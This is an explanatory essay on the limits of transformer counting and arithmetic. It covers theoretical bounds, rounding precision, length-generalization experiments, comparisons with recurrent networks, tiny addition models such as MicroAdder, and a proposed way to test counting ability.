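A transformer can still recover a total if one token, such as the first, has a distinctive mark. In an equal-weight average over n tokens, that mark makes up 1/n of the result, and a feed-forward layer can convert 1/n into n. The conversion gets harder as n grows because the values of 1/n get closer together. The difference between 1/10 and 1/11 is 0.0091, but the difference between 1/100 and 1/101 is 0.000099, so telling 100 from 101 takes about 92 times the precision needed to tell 10 from 11.

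### What the counting theorems assume

Yehudai and colleagues analyze how a transformer could count how many times a sequence's last token occurs in the sequence. Their theorems depend on the model's vocabulary size and its width, which is the number of activations at each position.

A single layer can count exactly if the width is at least as large as the vocabulary, because each token can then have its own direction in the activations and one equal-weight average keeps each token's share separate. If the vocabulary is at least twice the width, the directions have to overlap, and for some inputs the error grows at least as fast as the square root of the sequence's length.

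Another method works even with a large vocabulary. The head attends only to copies of the last token, so each of c copies gets a weight of 1/c. The feed-forward part then has to convert 1/c into c, and the number of units it needs to do this accurately grows in proportion to the length of the longest sequence.

Small models typically have widths of a few thousand and vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, so they don't meet the condition for the first method. But the theorem concerns worst-case inputs. A row of a's and commas contains only two kinds of token, which can easily have separate directions. The second method would need about 100 units to count 100 items, and the feed-forward layers of small models have thousands.

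A more general theorem covers transformers of any depth. It uses sequences of N identical tokens followed by one more token, which either matches them or is a different token with a very similar representation. The right answer changes by N between the two cases, although the input barely changes. A network that responds only gradually to changes in its input must therefore get at least one of them wrong by at least

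$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{(H K_1 K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d} - 1}$$

Here m is the vocabulary size, d the width, H the number of heads per layer and L the number of layers. R is the maximum size of a token's initial representation, and K₁ and K₂ limit how much the attention and feed-forward parts can magnify a difference.

A model with 8 billion parameters typically has a vocabulary of 128,000 and a width of 4,096, which makes the denominator about 0.0029. For N = 100, the theorem then guarantees an error only if the product in the numerator is below about 0.14. In a network with dozens of heads and layers, the product would normally be far larger, so the theorem sets no practical limit at 100 items.

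Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with widths of 16 to 64 and vocabularies of 16 to 512, and errors rose steadily as the vocabulary grew beyond the width. More layers and heads delayed the increase but didn't prevent it. This supports the account of overlapping directions, but it doesn't explain why a much wider model fails on one repeated letter.

Other theory suggests that transformers can represent more than they learn. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that they can express conditions built from polynomials in the symbol counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's times the number of c's.

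### Does the number of layers cap the count?

If a transformer counted by adding one in each layer, the number of layers would limit how far it could count. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) makes this argument and puts the limit at roughly the number of layers, or a fixed multiple of it. The explanation seems plausible because small models have a few dozen layers and often count to between 20 and 35.

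The number of layers doesn't explain the capacities of the six open models that Dai and Fan ran locally. Llama 3.3 70B has the most layers, 80, and the lowest capacity, 32. Gemma 4 26B has 30 layers and the highest capacity, 75. Attention also collects information from all the items at once, so a transformer doesn't need one layer per item.

### What rounding adds

The theorems also depend on how precisely the computer stores numbers. In the 16-bit BF16 format, the stored values of 1/n stay distinct up to n = 190, but 1/190 and 1/191 round to the same number. Storing the average in this format therefore wouldn't stop a model from counting 100 items.

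The limit is much lower if the model adds 1/n to an activation that is already about 1. BF16 rounds 1 + 1/14 and 1 + 1/15 to the same value, so even short counts can become indistinguishable. A model can avoid this by spreading the count over many activations, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it tracks the length of a line.

Precision matters more for multiplication than for addition. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cites proofs that transformers with fixed precision can represent the addition of numbers of any length, but not their multiplication. Adding two numbers never produces a column total above 19, while multiplying two N-digit numbers can produce partial products that total 81N in one column, or 324 for 4-digit numbers.

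BF16 stores whole numbers exactly up to 256, and then only in steps of 2. A model can split a larger total between several activations, so this limit doesn't make 4-digit multiplication impossible. But unlike addition, multiplication needs a more elaborate representation as the numbers get longer.

### Knowing that 51 follows 50

The clearest evidence that training fails to produce a general counting procedure comes from transformers trained only to count. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2025) trained models with one, two or four layers to write the running count at each position. The training sequences had 50 items, and the test sequences had up to 100.

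A model that has never seen the number 51 can't be expected to write it, so Chang and Bisk tried three ways of teaching the higher numbers without showing the model more than 50 of the items it had to count. They added the plain list of numbers to the training data, let the model count a different letter up to 100, or started some counts at a later number. With the third method, a sequence of no more than 50 items could start at 40 and continue with 41, 42 and so on.

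The table shows the accuracy of four-layer models beyond 50 items for five ways of representing position. Rotary codes, which Llama and Qwen models use, change how strongly tokens attend to one another according to the distance between them.

| Extra training | No code | Sine waves | Learned code | Rotary code | Single value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
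| Another letter up to 100 | 100% | 72% | 69% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Later starting numbers | 46% | 49% | 52% | 99% | 84% |

With the list of numbers, every model learned to recite the list perfectly. Three of the position codes also gave perfect counts up to 50 items, but not beyond. Models with these codes could recite 51 after 50 but couldn't count a sequence of 51 items. Models with a rotary code or no position code didn't learn to count even up to 50 in this format.

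Counting another letter to 100 helped much more, but by then the models had already seen sequences of 100 items and only had to transfer that to a new letter. The 99% for the rotary code with later starting numbers is the strongest sign of a general procedure, but the same model failed when Chang and Bisk tested it on sequences four times the training length.

These figures are optimistic because Chang and Bisk report the best of five training runs, at the point where it performed best. No position code worked for every task. The rotary code did best when counting started from later numbers, but it reached only 53% when the model had to count ten different letters in sequences longer than those in training.

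Yehudai and colleagues found the same weakness in a different setup. They trained transformers on sequences of 50 items and tested them on sequences of up to 400. Errors rose sharply as soon as the sequences exceeded the training length.

A language model trained on general text has a similar problem. Its training data presumably gives the exact length of 5-item lists much more often than of 75-item lists, so the model may learn the common totals without learning a method that works on longer lists. This would explain why counting capacities vary more with training than with model size, but nobody seems to have compared a model's counting boundary with the counted lists in its training data.

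### Why older recurrent networks extend better

Recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and update a stored state after each token. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that such a network can update a counter at every step. Counting the 51st item can then be the same operation as counting the fifth.

Chang and Bisk found that two older designs, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM, extended their counts perfectly with a single layer, except that the simple network did slightly worse when counting several different letters. Four-layer transformers failed at some of these tasks whichever position code they used, so architecture affected what the networks learned.

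The newer recurrent designs S4, Mamba and RWKV were less successful, and none of them extended its counts on all six versions of the task. Chang and Bisk suspect the reason is their simpler updates, which let them process many tokens in parallel during training. Replacing a transformer with a recurrent network therefore wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

A transformer can update its count step by step in a similar way when it writes the count out, because each written number becomes input for the next pass. This helps explain why Qwen3-8B could keep a written count correct far past the number of letters it could count without writing.

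### Ten-digit addition with 57 parameters

Training can also produce exact arithmetic in very small transformers. An early example is the one-layer model in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2024), which was trained only on addition. It calculated each digit of the answer in a separate stream, and the streams ran in parallel.

Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code produced the first two entries, which had 1,644 and 6,080 parameters. By spring 2026, the leaderboard listed a trained model with 62 parameters and a model with 10 parameters that its designer had set by hand, both of which got every test sum right.

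*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reduced the trained model to 57 parameters. Starting from random values, the model learned in about five minutes on one graphics chip and then solved all 10,010 test problems. *Infinity Machine* (October 2026) reported that an AI research agent had designed a 5-parameter model that passed the same test.

These totals understate how much information the models contain, because the contest counts a parameter once even if the network uses it in several places, and it doesn't count fixed position codes. The design therefore supplies part of the solution without adding to the count. Still, even the 6,080-parameter entry is less than a millionth the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, so a lack of parameters can't explain why small language models fail at addition.

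MicroAdder always adds two ten-digit numbers, padded with zeros where necessary, and digits with the same place value share a position code. The model therefore doesn't have to handle numbers of different lengths or work out which digits belong together. Larger models face both difficulties, and they often misalign digits.

MicroAdder also reads and writes the units digit first, so it can work out each carry from the column it has just finished, without looking ahead through a long run of columns that each sum to 9. In 52,714 + 37,288, the tens digits are 1 and 8, which sum to 9. A 0 in the tens place of the answer means that a carry arrived from the units and another must go to the hundreds, while a 9 would mean there was no carry.

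The choice of training problems also mattered. Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev trained the model on many more of them at first and then gradually reduced their share. About one in ten training runs of a 75-parameter model succeeded with an earlier version of this schedule, while all three runs of a 74-parameter model succeeded with the improved version. Three runs are few, but the difference suggests that training can easily fail to find a solution the network is able to represent.

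MicroAdder adds ten-digit numbers exactly, but its input format can't hold an eleventh digit, so its accuracy doesn't show that training has found a method for numbers of any length. Kasliwal's larger trained models failed on numbers just one digit longer than those they were trained on. A general language model also has to recognize the addition problem in ordinary text, handle numbers of different lengths and usually write the leading digit first.

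### Separating size from training in a test

A comparison of sizes should use models from the same family and release, with the same tokeniser and settings. The tester should try a range of lengths and report the length at which each model starts to fail. Testing at only one length can make a small shift in that boundary look like a new ability, or miss a large shift. Adding an older and a newer model of about the same size shows how much of a difference could come from changes between releases.

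With an open model, further training gives more direct evidence. A tester could train an adapter on rows of up to 60 a's and on rows of up to 100 b's, then test it on rows of 61 to 100 a's. A second adapter should learn only from rows of up to 60 items of either letter:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither adapter counts reliably up to 60 | the model or the training method can't learn the task easily |
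| Both count to 60, but neither counts 61 to 100 a's | the model learns the lengths it sees for each letter |
| Only the adapter trained on 100 b's counts 61 to 100 a's | the model can transfer a length to another letter but can't extend it |
| Both count 61 to 100 a's | the model may have learned a more general procedure |

The amount of text before each list should vary, as in a probing test. A model that passes at 100 should also be tested at 200 and 400, since the best transformer in Chang and Bisk's experiments worked at twice its training length but failed at four times that length. Running the same scan with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers would show whether rounding affects the boundary.
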